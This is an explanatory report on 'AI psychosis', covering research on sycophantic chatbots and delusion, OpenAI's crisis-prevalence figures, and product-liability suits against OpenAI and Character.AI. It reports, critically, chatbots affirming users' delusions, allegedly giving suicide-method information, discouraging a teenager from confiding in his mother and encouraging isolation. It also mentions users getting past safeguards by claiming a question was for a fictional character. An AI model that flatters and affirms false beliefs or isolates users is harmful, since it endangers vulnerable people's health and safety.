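*The Dynamics of Delusion* examines the narrower question of who keeps a delusion going within a conversation. It separates four kinds of influence: the user's on the chatbot, the chatbot's on the user, and that of each on their own later messages. Users had a strong effect on the chatbot, but it faded quickly. The chatbot's effect on users lasted longer. The strongest influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. In these logs, users often started a delusion that the chatbot then sustained. This is evidence against the idea that a chatbot only mirrors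 its user, but it doesn't show that the user would have stayed well without the chatbot.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling* uses a mathematical model to argue that even someone who reasons well could spiral into delusion. In a simplified example, a user is 20% confident in a theory (odds of 1 to 4) and assumes that a chatbot is twice as likely to agree with a true theory as with a false one. Each time it agrees, she should double her odds, so four agreements bring her to 4 to 1, or 80% confidence. Her reasoning is correct given her assumption, but a fully sycophantic chatbot would have agreed whether or not the theory was true, so its replies gave her no evidence. A model like this can show that a mechanism is plausible, but not whether it explains what happened to a particular person.

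In real cases, the possible causes are hard to separate. The paper opens with Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe. He reportedly took more ketamine on the chatbot's advice. Ketamine can distort a person's sense of reality by itself, so the drug might explain his beliefs, even if he took more of it because of the chatbot. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a similar problem. The clinicians concluded that the chatbot was one of several interacting factors in their patient's behavior and decline, rather than the primary cause.

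Heavy chatbot use can also be an effect of mania rather than its cause. Mania makes people sleep less, talk more and feel that they are on the verge of something enormous. Someone in the early stages may well spend whole nights talking to a chatbot, and a relative who finds the chats afterward will naturally think the chatbot use came first.

#### The skeptics and their critics

Some clinicians think the evidence doesn't yet justify the level of alarm. Joseph Pierre, a psychiatrist quoted in *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, calls troubling cases rare and more likely in people with existing mental health problems, although he accepts that they also occur in people without any. The literature review *The Parallel Consultation* concludes that the current evidence can suggest mechanisms but can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. In a 2025 commentary titled "AI psychosis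 is not a new threat", Per Carlbring and Gerhard Andersson compared AI psychosis with earlier delusions induced by media. As early as 1919, the psychoanalyst Viktor Tausk described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them. On this view, people who become psychotic build their delusions from the technology around them, which today often includes chatbots.

Unlike Tausk's machine, however, a chatbot answers. The psychiatrists Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions*, think chatbots differ from earlier technologies because they respond continuously, mirror the user's feelings and are always available. Cognitive behavioral therapy for psychosis works by gently testing a belief against reality, whereas a chatbot that keeps agreeing affirms the belief without testing it.

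Hudon and Stip also apply the stress-vulnerability model, in which psychosis develops when stress exceeds what a vulnerable person can cope with. Losing sleep or becoming isolated can cause such stress, and perhaps months of intense conversation with a chatbot can too. If that is right, showing that someone was vulnerable doesn't rule out the chatbot as a cause, because both could be necessary. Hudon and Stip present this as a framework for research and make no causal claim, but it does weaken the common argument that a prior diagnosis is enough to explain the psychosis.

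Two pieces of evidence don't depend on the campaign. The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in 2023, well before the wave of press reports, that chatbots might worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. Because he made this prediction in advance, it deserves more weight than an explanation made up afterward. He and his colleagues later searched psychiatric case notes and, according to a summary by Moore and colleagues, found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. Nobody had recruited these patients through a support group. But the chatbot's role in these cases is uncertain, and the notes can't show what would have happened without it.

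*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a 2026 paper by Morrin, Østergaard and others, responds to the skeptics from a clinical perspective. It describes a minority of users who drift over days or weeks into delusions or a suicidal crisis, often with no single moment when the danger becomes obvious. If that description is accurate, tests of single replies will miss much of the risk. The two University of Michigan psychosis specialists interviewed by Gavin think there is already enough evidence to justify public awareness and action by policymakers. They differ from the skeptics mainly over how much proof is needed before acting, rather than over the data. People often take precautions before they have proof, and how much proof to wait for depends on how burdensome the precaution is.

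#### What controlled research covers

Studies with a comparison group would give the best evidence about causes, but the most readily available ones measure something else. Moore and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which adults with depression, anxiety or an eating disorder improved more with a generative therapy chatbot than on a waiting list. This shows that a chatbot can affect someone's mental health, in this case for the better, but developers had built that one for treatment, so the trial provides little evidence about general assistants. Cheng and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2026 that sycophantic AI reduces people's prosocial intentions and promotes dependence, which are much milder effects than a delusion.

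*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* screened 3,137 articles and kept 119. Some found that chatbots respond badly to test cases, and others found that problematic use correlates with mental health symptoms. The articles on AI psychosis mostly proposed ways chatbots might reinforce delusions. Heavy use and symptoms would be correlated if chatbots made people ill, but also if unhappy people used them more.

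### How common is it?

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of a crisis, alongside *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It put possible signs of psychosis or mania at 0.07% of weekly users and signs of potential suicidal planning or intent at 0.15%, according to *OpenAI enhances ChatGPT's responses to mental health concerns*. These sound tiny until one applies them to the more than 800 million weekly users that TechBriefly (2025), in *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly*, gives as the base:

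- 0.07% of 800 million is 560,000 people.
- 0.15% of 800 million is 1.2 million people.

By February 2026 ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users. The same percentages would give 630,000 and 1.35 million users, but OpenAI had since changed its models, so the percentages may have changed too.

The estimate of 560,000 counts people whose conversations show signs of a problem, whether or not ChatGPT caused it, so it is not the number of people with AI psychosis. Many people go to chatbots because they are already struggling. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* puts the share who use them for mental health at roughly 25% to 50%, based on surveys in Germany, the UK and the US. Someone who tells ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts may have had them for years, and the reply may help.

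OpenAI's estimate that 560,000 users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week is weak evidence that ChatGPT causes either. The World Health Organization estimates that about one person in 300 has schizophrenia. At that rate, some 2.7 million of ChatGPT's 800 million users would have it, nearly five times OpenAI's figure. Not all of them would show symptoms in a given week, but existing illness could account for all 560,000 even if ChatGPT had never harmed anyone.

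Detection is also difficult, and OpenAI described these conversations as rare and hard to measure. Suppose that only 0.02% of users really showed signs of psychosis, and that the detection system wrongly flagged another 0.05%. The total would be 0.07%, and five out of seven flagged users would be false alarms. These figures are invented, but with something this rare, most of the flags from even a very accurate system can be wrong. The system can also miss people. Brooks's conversations were about mathematics, and the system may not flag a delusion that looks like enthusiastic work on encryption.

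Multiplying the weekly figure of 560,000 by the rate at which ChatGPT gives bad answers in safety tests also wouldn't give the number of people harmed. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card Sensitive Conversations* warns that its test error rates don't represent ordinary traffic, because the company built the tests around cases its models were handling badly. Multiplying the weekly figure by 52 wouldn't give a yearly total either, because the same person may show signs for months and be counted repeatedly.

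The Human Line Project's few hundred reports and OpenAI's half a million flagged users measure different things and therefore can't serve as a low and a high estimate of harm. The project's number depends on how many people have heard of it and want to report, while OpenAI's depends on how many are unwell and talk to ChatGPT about it. The number of people harmed could be larger than the first figure and far smaller than the second, so neither narrows it down much.

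Better figures would probably have to start with data from the companies. Moore and colleagues want them to share anonymized data on harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers and health authorities. Hudon and Stip suggest a reporting system like the one for side effects of medicines, together with studies of whether heavier use leads to more symptoms. OpenAI could also run a comparison that outsiders can't, because it knows when each user's ChatGPT gained memory across chats. It could check whether signs of psychosis became more common among those users afterward than among similar users who had the feature switched off.

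## The legal argument that a chatbot is a defective product

A family that sues OpenAI doesn't have to prove that chatbots are bad for people in general. It has to prove that one company's product injured one person in a way the law compensates. Most of the lawsuits rest on product liability, the law that makes a manufacturer pay for injuries caused by a defective product. The argument has five premises:

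1. The chatbot is a product.
2. Its design was defective, or the company's warnings were inadequate.
3. The company could have foreseen the harm.
4. The defect caused the injury.
5. No immunity protects the company.

Plaintiffs usually claim both strict liability and negligence. Strict liability makes a manufacturer pay for injuries caused by a defective product, however careful it was. Negligence requires a failure to take reasonable care, but it covers services as well as products. If a court ruled that ChatGPT is not a product, the strict liability claims would therefore fail, but the negligence claims could survive.

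Adam Raine's parents use both forms in *Raine v. OpenAI* and also claim wrongful death and unfair business practices. Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and started telling it about suicidal thoughts that November. His parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to think positively until January 2025, when it began giving him information about methods. They also allege that it later discouraged him from confiding in his mother. He died on April 11, 2025.

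### Is a chatbot a product?

Judges developed product liability for physical things such as cars and power tools. When Megan Garcia sued over her son's death, Character.AI argued that its app was software rather than a tangible good, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. Courts have also been reluctant to treat ideas as products. Two people who became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia sued its publisher, but a US appeals court rejected their product liability claim in 1991. Although the book was a physical object, their claim concerned its advice. If ChatGPT's replies are like that advice, strict liability doesn't cover them.

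In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on whether the app in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* was a product. She held that it was, as far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app" (quoted by the law professor Eric Goldman in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*). Her examples of possible defects included the lack of age checks and of ways to report problems.

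Goldman calls this distinction "completely nonsensical". He argues that choices about an app's design are part of its maker's expression, and that nobody can discuss a defect in an app without discussing what the app does. He adds that courts can't constitutionally order some fixes, such as age checks, so an app can't be defective for lacking them. That last argument weakened in June 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites, although the decision doesn't settle the matter for chatbots.

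His point about the blurred line is harder to answer. In a petition included with San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the lawyers who asked for the cases to go before one judge listed the features they consider defective: persistent memory, humanlike mannerisms, sycophancy, constant encouragement to continue the conversation and round-the-clock availability. A lawyer can describe memory or availability without quoting a reply, but has to read out what ChatGPT wrote to show a jury sycophancy, which looks a lot like suing over words.

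The best argument for treating sycophancy as a design defect is probably that it is a tendency across millions of responses, produced by training. OpenAI treated it that way when it withdrew the April 2025 update instead of correcting particular sentences. A tendency that a company can measure and roll back is close to an ordinary design choice. This argument is weaker when a family's case depends on one terrible message.

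### Was the design defective, or the warning inadequate?

A design defect is a fault in how a product was designed, rather than in how one unit was made. A California jury can find a design defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. To weigh the two, jurors consider how likely and how serious the harm is, whether a safer design was practical, and what it would have cost. Once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

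In an amended complaint, the Raines allege that before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI removed rules that automatically ended a conversation when a monitoring system detected suicidal thoughts or planning. They also allege that OpenAI told ChatGPT to assume that users had good intentions, which made it less likely to treat a message as a sign of danger. If they prove the first allegation, they will have a strong argument that a safer design was practical, because OpenAI had already used one.

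OpenAI could still defend the change. Many people who tell ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts are not about to act on them, and ending the conversation could leave someone alone at a bad moment. OpenAI estimates that more than a million users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent, and the rule would affect them. But the company had options between ending the chat and carrying on as before, such as having ChatGPT keep talking but refuse to give any information about methods.

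In its formal answer in November 2025, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. It also argued that he had got around the safeguards by giving harmless reasons for his questions, such as building a character. In California, this misuse defense generally works only if the company couldn't reasonably have foreseen the misuse. OpenAI would struggle to show that, because pretending that a question is for a story is one of the best-known ways to get around a chatbot's rules.

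The hundred referrals are better evidence for OpenAI, though not decisive. They suggest that the company had considered the risk and built a safeguard, but also that ChatGPT repeatedly detected the danger and continued to discuss it anyway.

Failure to warn is a separate claim, because a reasonably designed product can still need a warning about a risk that users wouldn't guess. In Florida, Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off Character.AI if she had known its dangers, and Conway found that enough for the claim to proceed. Goldman questions whether a company has to warn a parent who never used the app. For a child's product it may well have to, since the parent is the one who can act on the warning.

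The April 2025 update can't have caused Adam's death, because OpenAI began releasing it 13 days after he died. The Raines therefore have to show that the earlier version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI considered normal, was defective.

### Could the company have foreseen the harm?

Negligence requires a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. A company has to foresee only the general kind of harm, not the exact event. Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* describes a filing in which Garcia argued that the defendants knew, or should have known, how their chatbot would behave. As evidence, she cited warnings from Google employees, made before Character.AI existed, that people might read too much meaning into a language model's text. Conway accepted that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing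 the app to the public, and that they were in a position to control that risk.

The Raines go further and allege that OpenAI's monitoring system repeatedly flagged Adam's own messages for self-harm and that nobody acted. OpenAI could reply that automatic flags are numerous and often wrong, and that a score assigned by software doesn't mean any person knew about the risk. That reply is less persuasive the more a company advertises its monitoring as a safeguard.

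Under the legal theory of negligent undertaking, someone who takes on the job of protecting others, even voluntarily, has to do it with reasonable care. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed for an individual user, includes a count of negligent undertaking. One awkward result of the theory is that a company could face more liability for monitoring users badly than for not monitoring them at all.

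#### The Florida State University case

OpenAI has contested duty most directly in cases where a user killed other people. Vandana Joshi, the widow of Tiru Chabba, alleges that ChatGPT reinforced the beliefs of the man accused of the Florida State University attack and failed to flag his messages for human review. According to News4JAX's *Family sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT helped Florida State shooter plan attack* (2026), her claims include defective design and negligent entrustment, or giving something dangerous to a person likely to misuse it, such as lending a car to a drunk driver.

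In September 2026 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the man planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A company spokesperson had earlier said that ChatGPT gave factual answers available from many public sources and did not encourage harm, according to ABC News' *Lawsuit blames ChatGPT maker OpenAI for bot helping plan a mass shooting*.

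The duty to warn at issue in Joshi's case differs from the failure to warn in product liability. A drug company warns customers about its drug, but the question in Joshi's case is whether OpenAI had to warn somebody about a customer. American law generally imposes no duty to protect people from a third party. The main exceptions involve special relationships, and the best known comes from a 1976 California decision about psychotherapists whose patients threaten an identifiable person.

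OpenAI has made the same argument about the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. It denies having a psychotherapist's "special duty to warn", according to *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), a post on the blog Bot Mutiny, which relies on TechCrunch's reporting. The comparison with therapists helps OpenAI because therapists have training, a limited number of patients and a professional relationship with each of them.

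In Tumbler Ridge, though, OpenAI can't easily say it knew nothing. It had flagged and banned the shooter's account in June 2025, and employees discussed whether to call the police, according to *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI points out that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These figures support its claim that the safeguards worked, but they also weaken any claim that it couldn't see the danger.

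Joshi can argue that if ChatGPT's design was defective, OpenAI owed her husband a safer one, whether or not it owed him a warning. Product liability already protects bystanders, such as a pedestrian hit by a car with bad brakes, and the carmaker's duty to that pedestrian doesn't depend on a duty to call the police. But she would have to identify a defect in answers that OpenAI describes as ordinary public information.

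### Did the defect cause the death?

In court, jurors decide whether a defect more likely than not caused harm to a particular person. In California, the plaintiff must show that the defect was a substantial factor in the harm. It doesn't have to be the only factor, but it isn't a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it.

OpenAI's answer in *Raine* focuses on causes other than ChatGPT. The company wrote that Adam had shown serious risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used ChatGPT. It also cited his statements that he had gotten information from another AI service and a website, and that he had reached out to people he trusted, who ignored him.

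Each of these facts weakens a different part of the parents' case. If Adam could easily find the same information elsewhere, getting it from ChatGPT may have made no difference. But a website can't persuade a boy to hide his feelings from his mother, so this objection doesn't affect the allegation that ChatGPT isolated him. His earlier suicidal thoughts matter too, although the law doesn't excuse a defendant because the injured person was fragile. The Raines will presumably emphasize that Adam had lived with those thoughts for years and died within months of the alleged change in ChatGPT's replies. A jury could also see that timing as a sign that his illness was getting worse.

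#### Suicide as an intervening act

Courts traditionally treated suicide as an intervening act, a free decision that breaks the chain of causation between a defendant's carelessness and the death. Under an influential 1960 California decision, a negligent defendant is not liable if the person who died understood the act and could have controlled the impulse, but may be liable if the defendant caused a mental state in which the person could not control it.

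That rule may explain some of the language in the coordination petition. The lawyers describe all five deaths in the first eight cases, including Adam's, as results of harms "such as AI-related delusional disorder". Like "AI psychosis", that isn't a recognized diagnosis, and the allegations about Adam mostly concern despair and secrecy, not delusions. But alleging a disorder that overwhelmed someone's control is more useful in court than describing a sad conversation.

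Plaintiffs have another reply that doesn't depend on a diagnosis. An intervening act usually doesn't excuse a defendant when it is the very danger the defendant should have guarded against. A hospital that leaves a suicidal patient unwatched can't escape liability by pointing out that the patient chose to die. Unlike a hospital, OpenAI had no custody of Adam, but it built safeguards specifically for suicidal users.

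#### User responsibility and terms of use

OpenAI also argues that Adam broke its terms of use, which forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. This seems weak as a complete defense, because minors in California can usually cancel their contracts, and a rule against self-harm does little to protect someone who is already suicidal. Jay Edelson, the Raines' lawyer, has called OpenAI's requests for material about Adam's memorial services "despicable".

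A user's responsibility can still reduce what a company pays. California divides damages according to fault, so if a jury set damages at $10 million and put 40% of the fault on the user, the company would owe $6 million. Jurors may be less willing to assign much fault to a 16-year-old who died than to an adult.

### The claims based on California's penal code

Some families also use criminal law in their civil suits, under a rule called negligence per se. If a defendant broke a law meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred, the court presumes that it was careless. According to the petition, four of the first eight ChatGPT cases cite section 401(a) of the penal code, which makes it a crime to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide. The Raines' negligence claims don't cite it.

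The obvious difficulty is proving that OpenAI acted "deliberately". A reply from ChatGPT can read like encouragement, but nobody at OpenAI wrote it or knew the person who received it. The families can show that OpenAI deliberately made ChatGPT warm and agreeable, but that is very different from wanting anyone to die.

The parents of Zane Shamblin, who died at 23, also cite section 192(b), which covers involuntary manslaughter. That crime requires a criminal lack of caution but no intent to kill, so it fits their case somewhat better. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son to isolate himself, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). They would still have to prove causation and carelessness much worse than the ordinary kind. Penal code claims draw attention to how serious the allegations are, but the design claims look more likely to succeed.

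### Does an immunity protect the company?

#### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a stranger posts harmful advice on a forum, the injured reader can sue the stranger but usually not the forum. Social media companies have relied on this for decades.

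ChatGPT writes its own replies, so it is hard to identify a "someone else" who provided them. OpenAI's model generated the words, and the statute counts anyone responsible even "in part" for creating information as a provider of it. That rule counters a defense a company might raise, that the user's prompts and other people's writing in the training data supplied the content. Joshi expected the defense and addressed it in her complaint. Her lawyers compare ChatGPT to a consumer product rather than a passive platform, according to Law Commentary's *OpenAI Sued Over Alleged Role of ChatGPT*.

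Character.AI and Google didn't base their motion to dismiss Garcia's case on Section 230. A Section 230 defense might have some force for a character that a user had designed and shared, but Garcia alleged that even those characters depended mainly on Character.AI's own programming and training.

#### The First Amendment

Free speech is the more serious obstacle. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* reports that Character.AI argued courts have consistently dismissed claims against media companies over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. In 1988, a California appeals court rejected a suit by parents who blamed Ozzy Osbourne's music for their son's suicide. If a chatbot's replies have the same protection as a song, most of these lawsuits will fail, however bad the replies were.

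Conway first ruled that Character.AI could assert its users' right to receive speech, much as a beer seller had once gone to court over the rights of young men who couldn't legally buy beer. She then wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". The defendants had compared chatbots with video games and social media without explaining which shared features deserved protection. Video games are protected because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, and she wanted a comparable explanation of why the words a language model strings together deserve protection.

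Critics found this baffling. Goldman argues that strung-together words are the definition of speech and that the only real question is who is speaking. The free-speech group FIRE calls the analysis in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* "cursory". The critics have a point, because people have a right to read many things regardless of how someone produced them, and a rule that AI text isn't speech would let the government censor it freely.

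But the families don't need such a broad rule. They can accept that chatbot replies are speech and argue that a law about safe design may still apply to the machine that produces them. Joshi made roughly this argument in October 2026, saying that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Whether it succeeds depends on where design ends and content begins, which is also unclear in the product claim.

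The two defenses are also hard to combine, because a company invoking Section 230 wants to show that the chatbot's words are someone else's, while the strongest free-speech defense treats them as the company's own expression. Goldman suggests that the defendants in *Garcia* may have relied on users' rights because this let them avoid naming a speaker.

### What the Garcia ruling left open

Conway was deciding a motion to dismiss, so she had to assume Garcia's factual allegations were true. She didn't decide whether the app was defective or had caused Sewell Setzer's death. She left the speech question for later and allowed most of the claims to continue, including claims that Google supplied a component and helped in the wrongdoing. She dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because she didn't consider the conduct outrageous enough.

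The Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, called the decision "truly historic" in *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025). The decision was important as a signal to other families, but it is a limited precedent because other courts don't have to follow a federal trial judge in Florida. A defendant has no automatic right to appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. FIRE filed a brief in June 2025 supporting an early appeal on the speech question, but the parties agreed to settle before any appeals court decided it.

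Later rulings have not addressed the central questions. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a federal suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions. The dispute was over whether a related state case made the federal one unnecessary, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Seeborg's decision therefore does not support the claim that ChatGPT is a product.

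### Why an adult delusion case is harder

Allan Brooks makes the same basic claims as the Raines, except for wrongful death. Both cases raise the question of whether ChatGPT is a product, but they differ in almost every other way.

A defect is harder to prove, because Brooks's conversations contained few of the warning signs that safety systems check for. Encouraging someone who is excited about mathematics is usually good teaching. His lawyers have to show where encouragement became a design fault, and a rule that discouraged every ambitious amateur would make ChatGPT worse for many people. His best evidence may be that he asked ChatGPT whether he was crazy and it reassured him. Gemini's rejection of the same claims also helps his case, although that response didn't follow weeks of conversation with him.

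Brooks has an advantage over the Raines only on foreseeability. His spiral began soon after OpenAI withdrew the April update, so the company could hardly claim it had never considered the risk. It could argue that it had fixed the problem, and Brooks would then have to show that the restored version was still unsafe.

The plaintiff's causation argument avoids the problem of suicide as an intervening act, and he reports no history of mental illness. But his injury is psychological, and courts tend to be more cautious about distress without a physical injury. OpenAI can also point out that he chose, as an adult, to keep talking to the chatbot for weeks, and he can't rely on a minor's right to cancel a contract.

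Other adults face a different mix of problems. A California man with bipolar disorder alleges that he shared intense delusions with ChatGPT and that it drove him deeper into them, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. He can argue more easily than Brooks that the danger was visible in his messages, but OpenAI can point to his existing illness as an obvious alternative cause. Paul Hebert says ChatGPT harmed him psychologically in 2025, and his claims include intentional infliction of emotional distress, Tech Observer reports. Conway rejected that claim in *Garcia* partly because any such conduct was aimed at the son, not the mother who was suing. Hebert avoids that problem because he is suing over his own conversations, but he still has to persuade a judge that what ChatGPT did to him was outrageous.

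## How the lawsuits were organized and what they have produced

A family needs expert witnesses and access to OpenAI's internal records to prove that ChatGPT was defective and caused an injury. Few families could pay for that on their own, so the lawyers who brought the early cases looked for many clients with similar claims against the company. They could then use one investigation for all of them.

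### The firms and how they divide the work

The Social Media Victims Law Center is a private law firm, not a charity. Tech Justice Law, formerly the Tech Justice Law Project, combines litigation with policy work. The two had been working on chatbot injuries since July 2024, according to the petition published with San Francisco Superior Court's coordination order. They filed Megan Garcia's suit in October 2024, and by November 2025 they had six cases against Character.AI in federal courts.

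Tech Justice Law began preparing the first suit against OpenAI in the summer of 2025, using what it had learned from the Character.AI cases. It and Edelson PC filed the Raines' suit in August. By mid-November, Tech Justice Law no longer represented the Raines. The petition does not include a reason. Tech Justice Law and the Law Center had meanwhile filed seven other suits, so the plaintiffs' lawyers were now split into two groups.

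Edelson PC advertises an internal lab of computer forensic investigators, which is useful when the main evidence is a chat history. The Lanier Law Firm joined the suit over Zane Shamblin's death. Its lawyer Rachel Lanier recently co-led the trial team that won a $6 million jury verdict against Meta and YouTube in a social media addiction case, according to the firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*.

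| Firm | Against Character.AI | Against OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Social Media Victims Law Center | Garcia's suit and five others | Seven suits of November 2025; Habib |
| Tech Justice Law | The same six suits | Raine (until late 2025); the same seven suits; Habib, Hill, Works, Gates |
| Edelson PC | – | Raine; Suzanne Adams's estate; Tumbler Ridge families |
| Lanier Law Firm | – | Shamblin |
| McKool Smith | – | Hill; Works |

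### How the firms find clients and get paid

Some clients come through the Human Line Project, and others find a lawyer after reading about an earlier case. Firms also advertise. Edelson PC (2026), for example, has a web page explaining what an AI lawsuit is and which kinds it files. The Law Center and Tech Justice Law wrote in their petition that they were looking into dozens of other potential claimants.

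A lawyer may look into a claim and then decline it. Lawyers have good reason to prefer clients with severe injuries and complete chat logs, and to turn away people with milder injuries or no records. The number of lawsuits is therefore a poor measure of how many people chatbots have harmed, and the plaintiffs aren't typical of people who report harm.

Neither the petition nor the court's order sets out the firms' fees. American injury lawyers usually work for a contingency fee, where the firm pays the costs in advance, takes a share of any money the client receives, and gets nothing if the case fails. If the firm's share is a third and the costs are $300,000, a $3 million jury award would leave the client with $1.7 million. If the jury found for OpenAI, the firm would lose the $300,000 and the time it spent.

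This gives law firms a strong reason to share costs. The lawyers estimated that preparing the first eight cases would require testimony from at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses. If they questioned the same 20 employees separately for each case, they would need 160 sessions instead of 20. Sharing also makes smaller claims affordable. A firm might not spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on a case like Allan Brooks's, in which nobody died, but it can add his case to a group whose main costs others are already paying.

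An advocacy organization has aims besides compensation, such as winning a ruling that other families can use. These aims can conflict with a client's interests, because a ruling takes years and a settlement can end the strain of a lawsuit sooner. American legal ethics rules let the client decide whether to settle.

### JCCP 5431: from eight suits to 33

Fortune (2025) reports that lawyers brought the seven suits of November 6, 2025 on behalf of six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. They filed four of the suits in Los Angeles and three in San Francisco, where the Raines' case was already pending. Without coordination, the eight cases could have gone to eight judges, each deciding separately whether ChatGPT is a product.

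On November 14 the lawyers petitioned to bring all eight lawsuits before one judge in a coordination proceeding. Each plaintiff in such a proceeding keeps a separate claim and has to prove their own injury, whereas in a class action a few people sue on behalf of everyone.

A judge deciding on such a petition weighs, among other things, whether the questions the cases share matter more than those specific to each case. The lawyers argued that all eight concerned GPT-4o and harm in or after April 2025, and differed only in minor ways, such as the plaintiffs' ages and whether someone had died. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* warns that the petition is "a partisan presentation", and this part overstates how similar the cases are. One case involves a teenager who confided suicidal thoughts, and another involves a recruiter who believed he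 had broken encryption. The Raines also say that ChatGPT's replies became dangerous in January 2025, not April.

California courts don't require the cases to be that similar, though. The lawyers cited a decision in which an appeals court favored coordinating 600 breast implant cases, even though they involved different manufacturers, designs and injuries. Eight suits against the maker of one chatbot easily met that standard.

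Judge Stephen Murphy heard the petition on January 30, 2026 and granted it on February 3. Four more suits had joined by then, for a total of 12. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13, probably because the lawyers had also listed a suit by Taylor Rose Knowlton. Murphy left hers out for the time being because he had no proof that the parties had received proper notice.

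#### Why OpenAI agreed and two plaintiffs objected

OpenAI filed a brief supporting its opponents' petition. The Raines and First County Bank, both represented by Edelson PC, objected. The bank represents the estate of Suzanne Adams, who was killed by her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg. Murphy's order doesn't include the objectors' reasons or OpenAI's.

Coordination lets OpenAI hand over one set of documents and have its executives questioned once. It also prevents conflicting rulings. Without it, a Los Angeles judge could call ChatGPT a product, a San Francisco judge could disagree, and every later plaintiff would try to file in Los Angeles. Coordination also brought a stay, or pause, which OpenAI had already requested. But OpenAI accepted a serious risk, because losing an important motion before one judge means losing it in every coordinated case.

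Coordination let the Law Center and Tech Justice Law share costs and gave them a stronger position in settlement talks. They wrote that mass torts almost never settle until someone has gathered the cases. This makes sense, since a defendant gains little by paying one family while dozens of others are still suing.

The Raines had more to lose from coordination because they had sued ten weeks before the next group, OpenAI had answered their complaint, and their case, about a 16-year-old's death, might have reached a jury first. Coordination meant waiting for newer cases and sharing decisions with other lawyers. The Adams case fits the group less well, since Adams's estate is suing over her son's conversations with ChatGPT and, as Fortune (2025) reports, also named Microsoft as a defendant. Murphy could have left both cases out but included them, presumably because a judge running a coordination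 proceeding can still treat an unusual case separately.

The coordination covers only California state courts, so it does not include the federal suit by Soelberg's own estate. OpenAI argued that suing in both systems was improper "forum shopping", or looking for the friendliest court. Judge Richard Seeborg rejected that argument in April, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

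#### The stay and what followed

Murphy's order paused all twelve cases until a permanent judge took over. Neither side could ask the court to force the other to produce evidence, and OpenAI couldn't ask it to dismiss a complaint. The lawyers only had to keep discussing, in good faith, the evidence requests they had already made. Such delays usually favor defendants over families waiting for answers.

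The cases went to Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that plaintiffs' lawyers told him at a July 24 hearing that about two dozen suits could soon become 50 or more. Swift expects the litigation to last for years. In August, Schulman approved a leadership team that the plaintiffs' lawyers had jointly proposed, with four co-lead counsel, including Rachel Lanier, a liaison counsel and a six-member steering committee. *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (MLex, 2026) reports that he also said he would restructure the team if its members failed to cooperate. Given the disagreement in January, this warning was probably more than a formality.

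Lead counsel in such proceedings usually argue the shared motions and question the company's witnesses on behalf of all the plaintiffs. Courts often pay them out of other plaintiffs' recoveries, which gives firms a financial reason to want the job. A family whose own lawyer isn't among the lead counsel keeps its claim but has less say in how the shared issues are argued.

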